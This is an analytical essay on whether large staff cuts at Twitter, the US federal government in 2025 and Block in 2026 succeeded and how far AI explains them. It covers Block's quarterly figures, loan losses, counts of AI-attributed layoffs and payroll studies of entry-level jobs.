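Twitter clearly didn't need 8,000 people to keep its servers running. The site survived the job cuts, though many people had expected it to collapse within days. It did become less reliable for a while. The monitoring group NetBlocks counted at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in the whole of 2022, and in March one engineer's mistaken change broke links across the site.

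Those people had also sold advertising and moderated posts. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. He had meanwhile restored banned accounts, begun selling verification badges and quarrelled publicly with advertisers, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from losing staff. The effect on moderation is a little clearer. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that the company had cut its trust and safety engineers by 80%, and that its median response time had become 20% slower for reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for reports of hateful direct messages.

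Whether the cut succeeded therefore depends on the measure of success. Someone who checked only whether the site loaded would conclude that four in five employees had been unnecessary, but an advertiser or a user who reported abuse might disagree.

### The American government in 2025

The Trump administration cut the federal workforce in 2025, at first through Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. According to the government's personnel office, about 317,000 employees left that year and 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. The administration's methods did not single out people whose work was useless. Most of those who left resigned or retired, many under an offer of several months' pay, and managers dismissed recent recruits because they were easier to dismiss.

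Some US government agencies cut staff in 2025 and then tried to bring many of them back. The Associated Press reported that the Energy Department dismissed up to 350 people in February from the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, then withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals within days. The department said it had dismissed fewer than 50. In September, the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings, asked hundreds of former employees to return after about seven months on full pay. Meanwhile, it had incurred extra costs by staying in dozens of buildings whose leases had ended or were due to end.

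Auditors have examined a few of the cuts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Education Department had spent between $28.5 million and $38 million on civil rights staff whom it had put on leave and barred from working. Between March and September 2025, the department received more than 9,000 discrimination complaints and resolved over 7,000, but it dismissed about 90% of the resolved complaints. Dismissals are common in ordinary years too, so this doesn't prove that the civil rights office neglected its work, but the number of closed cases alone can't show whether it did that work properly.

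The administration also closed programmes it disliked and changed the purpose of many agencies. A job can become unnecessary because the government has abandoned the job's purpose, but that doesn't show the job never had one.

### Block cuts two fifths of its staff

The best-documented recent case is Block, Dorsey's payments company. It runs Square, which provides payment systems for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, which lets people send, spend and borrow money. On 26 February 2026, Block announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey wrote in the *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that a much smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better". He soon expanded this view into a theory that AI can take over the work of a hierarchy.

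Estrada (2026) interviewed Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Ahuja said managers had planned the cuts from the ground up, without a target percentage, and had tried to protect reliability, compliance and new product development. She acknowledged that those who stayed would have more work in the near term. Some tasks therefore passed to colleagues, as happened when managers lost their secretaries.

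Block soon rehired a few people. *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that some returned after their managers argued for them, and Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) quotes one who learned that the layoff had been a "clerical error". Another employee, quoted in People Matters' *Block corrects some layoffs, rehires few employees after 4,000 job cuts*, said that Block had rehired enough people to keep Square and the website builder Weebly running, though their teams were still below full strength. Four people are only 0.1% of those laid off. The count relies largely on public posts, so it may be too low, but nothing suggests that Block reversed a large share of the layoffs.

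The company's results have been good. The table combines figures from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) with third-quarter results from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Gross profit is revenue minus direct costs. Adjusted operating income also subtracts most other expenses, including salaries, but not legal settlements or the cost of the layoffs. Growth rates compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

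| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth in gross profit | Growth in consumer lending | Adjusted operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% | 51% | $480 million |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | 69% | $588 million |
| Q1 2026 (layoffs announced) | $2.91 billion | 27% | 82% | $728 million |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | 59% | $864 million |
| Q3 2026 | $3.23 billion | 22% | 40% | $923 million |

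In the third quarter, adjusted operating income was 92% higher than a year before. At least three explanations fit these figures.

Block may have had too many people. It employed 13,000 in late 2023, when Dorsey told staff that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Fortune, 2024). It had already laid off about 1,000 people in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025 before the big cut, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* in The Block, a news site unrelated to the company. Less than three weeks before the big cut, Fortune (2026) reported that up to a tenth of the staff might lose their jobs in an overhaul that had begun in 2024. Dorsey has said that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, partly because it built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but that it corrected this structure in 2024. If thousands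 of employees still had too little useful work, Block could have raised its profits by dismissing them without any AI.

AI may also have made the remaining employees much more productive. Ahuja told Estrada that she doesn't think the cut was "about bloat". She cited a 40% productivity gain per engineer since September 2025, and a risk model that once took a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that. By June 2026 AI agents were helping to write and review nearly all of Block's code changes. Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reports Dorsey's claim that the company now develops and releases products faster. These are management's own accounts, and more code isn't necessarily more valuable. But Block launched several products in the second quarter, including a mobile phone plan, which would be surprising if it had run badly short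 of engineers.

A third possibility is that most of the profit came from lending and would have arrived without the layoffs. Lending was already growing quickly in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the category that includes loans accounted for $387 million of the $629 million increase in gross profit, or about three fifths. Block had also put $1.8 billion into expanding its lending over the previous twelve months, and it spent 21% more on sales and marketing than a year earlier. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also reports that the American economy grew in the third quarter at its fastest pace in a year.

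The three explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on what would have happened otherwise. If Block was overstaffed, it could have made the same cut without AI. If AI made the difference, the same cut a few years earlier would have left important work undone. If lending drove the results, a Block with 10,000 employees would also have had a very good year. Nobody can observe these alternatives, and one company's accounts aren't enough to show how much each explanation matters.

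### What the profit figures can show

Ahuja's main evidence against overstaffing was gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. She expected about $2 million in 2026. The earlier increases are some evidence for her claim, though part of them came from earlier layoffs. The jump to $2 million comes mostly from dividing profit by fewer employees.

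Block made a gross profit of $10.36 billion in 2025. That is about $1.04 million per employee with a staff of 10,000, and $1.73 million with 6,000. The layoffs alone therefore raise gross profit per employee by two thirds, even if nobody works faster and the company earns nothing extra. In February Block forecast a gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026, which would be $2.03 million per employee after the layoffs, compared with $1.22 million without them.

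Gross profit usually doesn't fall right after a layoff. A café that bought a Square terminal last year keeps paying fees on each sale, even if Block, Square's parent company, has dismissed the engineers who designed it. Their salaries don't affect gross profit either, because Block counts product development as an operating expense. A company could dismiss everyone except the people who keep its servers running and still report high gross profit for a few months.

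Loan losses are an operating expense too, so gross profit includes what Block earns from loans but doesn't subtract what customers fail to repay. According to Shaju and Srivastava, losses on transactions, loans and other customer debts rose by 65.6% in the third quarter, to $601.7 million. Subtracting them from gross profit in both years reduces its growth from 22% to between 14 and 15%.

New lending grew by only 40% in that quarter, so losses grew faster than loans. Block says loss rates for comparable groups of Cash App borrowers remain healthy, and it expects the growth in losses to slow. Rapid lending can temporarily make a company's results look better, because the company earns fees from new customers before it learns how many will stop paying.

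Adjusted operating income is a better measure, since it subtracts salaries and loan losses. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block expects the February cut to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million. If the forecast is right, the savings explain about half of that increase, and adjusted operating income would still have risen by 45 to 50% without them. The savings would be the same whether AI had replaced the departed employees or they had never had enough to do.

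The 92% also leaves out $435 million of charges in the third quarter, mostly for legal cases. Subtracting such charges from both years' figures leaves an increase of only about 6%.

The known cases against Block concern events before the layoffs, so it would be unfair to blame the layoffs for them. In November Block agreed in principle to pay about $442.5 million to people who had bought its shares between February 2020 and August 2024 (secwatch.observer, *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action*, 2026). *Block to pay $45M to states for fraud on Cash App* (Berry, 2026) describes a settlement with 46 states over allegations of deceptive marketing and missing fraud protections. That settlement also requires Block to honour a $175 million agreement with a federal regulator, made in the last days of the Biden administration, more than a year before the layoffs.

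### More cuts in November

On 4 November, the day after it published its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert, an entertainment site summarising a Business Insider report, says the message named customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. It mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI specifically. Block hasn't disclosed how many jobs it is cutting.

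In February Dorsey had defended making one large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The November round may mean that the first cut left too many people in these departments, or that the tools improved over the summer. It also means that the test is still running, since Block's results so far date from just after its first reorganisation.

Two of the affected departments are worth watching. Risk operations lost staff while loan losses were growing faster than loans, though nobody outside the company knows what those employees did. Customer operations lost staff a month after court filings revealed a Federal Trade Commission investigation. According to Insider Monkey's *Block (XYZ) Grew Lending-Led Gross Profit 43%*, the commission is looking into whether Block gave too little help to customers whose accounts were frozen. It isn't clear whether any such problem began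 before or after the February layoffs.

### How many layoffs does AI explain?

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so the layoffs attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the total. Block's February cut would be about 2% of Goldman's count.

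The count could be wrong in either direction because it relies on what companies say. They have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, since "we adopted AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". Block's shares rose by almost 20% after its announcement. Within days, Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) reported suspicions that companies were attributing ordinary cost-cutting to AI. Andreessen also holds this view.

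Companies seem less eager to mention AI on official forms. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs to tick a box if technology or automation is a cause. About 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box. Some may have feared bad publicity, so this doesn't prove that AI played no part. But if a company credits AI when it talks to investors and leaves the box empty, it is giving an incomplete account to either the investors or the state.

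Companies have less reason to distort their answers in an anonymous survey. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed firms in its region in August 2025, only 1% of service firms said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months. The survey predates Block's cut and the more capable agents of 2026.

Goldman's count can also be too low. A firm that stops hiring juniors, or doesn't replace a clerk who retires, makes no announcement. Even Block's November layoffs might not be counted, because the message to staff didn't mention AI.

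### What has happened to clerical and entry-level jobs?

Payroll records can show changes that companies don't announce. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

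Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which might have hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing occupations within the same firm, and still found the decline. The comparison accounts for shocks that affect a whole company equally, but a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI.

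Harvard researchers Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found a similar result in 2025 using data on about 285,000 American firms. After firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the difference came from slower hiring, not layoffs. The firms that adopted AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the finding is consistent with the theory that a senior employee with AI can take on a junior's tasks.

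The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption across the American labour market in October 2025. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. This is compatible with a sharp fall in employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, because they are a small share of all workers. Danish records of individual chatbot users showed no effect on average pay or hours up to the end of 2024.

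Losses of clerical jobs are harder to interpret because the number of these jobs was already falling. If a country loses 3% of its secretaries in a year, AI explains only the part of the loss that exceeds those of earlier years. All of these studies use data from before the stronger AI agents of 2026. They also don't show that the lost jobs were useless, since AI may be doing the same work.

### Why harm may take years to appear

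Block's third-quarter results cover a period that ended seven months after the announcement. That is long enough to notice unanswered phone calls, but it may be too short to show the effect of losing oversight, which mostly prevents rare events. Suppose a company spends 2 million euros a year on a team that checks for fraud, and without the team it would have a 10% chance each year of a fraud that costs 50 million. Dismissing the team would save 2 million euros a year but lose an average of 5 million a year to fraud. In the first year, nine out of ten companies that did this would see only the saving. After five years, 41% would have suffered at least one such fraud.

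Lost coordination can also stay hidden just after a layoff, because the people who remain still know why a procedure exists and whom to call in another department, and they may work longer hours to cover the gaps. Some of them then leave, and their replacements have nobody to ask. Two teams may build the same thing for months before anyone finds out.

The Internal Revenue Service shrank from about 103,000 employees in January 2025 to 77,000 by May, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The agency generally has three years to audit a return, so the government may not know until 2028 or later how much tax it failed to collect on returns filed in 2025.

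The possibility of later harm can also become an excuse for never cutting any jobs, because someone determined to keep a job can always say the trial was too short. Anyone who makes this argument should be able to name the harm, say roughly how often it would happen and say where it would first be noticed. For Block, that means checking outages, fraud losses, unpaid loans, customer complaints and penalties from regulators.

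The shareholders' lawsuit gives some idea of how long any problems from the layoffs could take to surface. It covers shares bought from February 2020, but the shareholders didn't sue until January 2025, and Block didn't agree to settle until November 2026. If the layoffs weakened Block's controls, a similar delay would mean a lawsuit in about 2031 and a settlement in late 2032.
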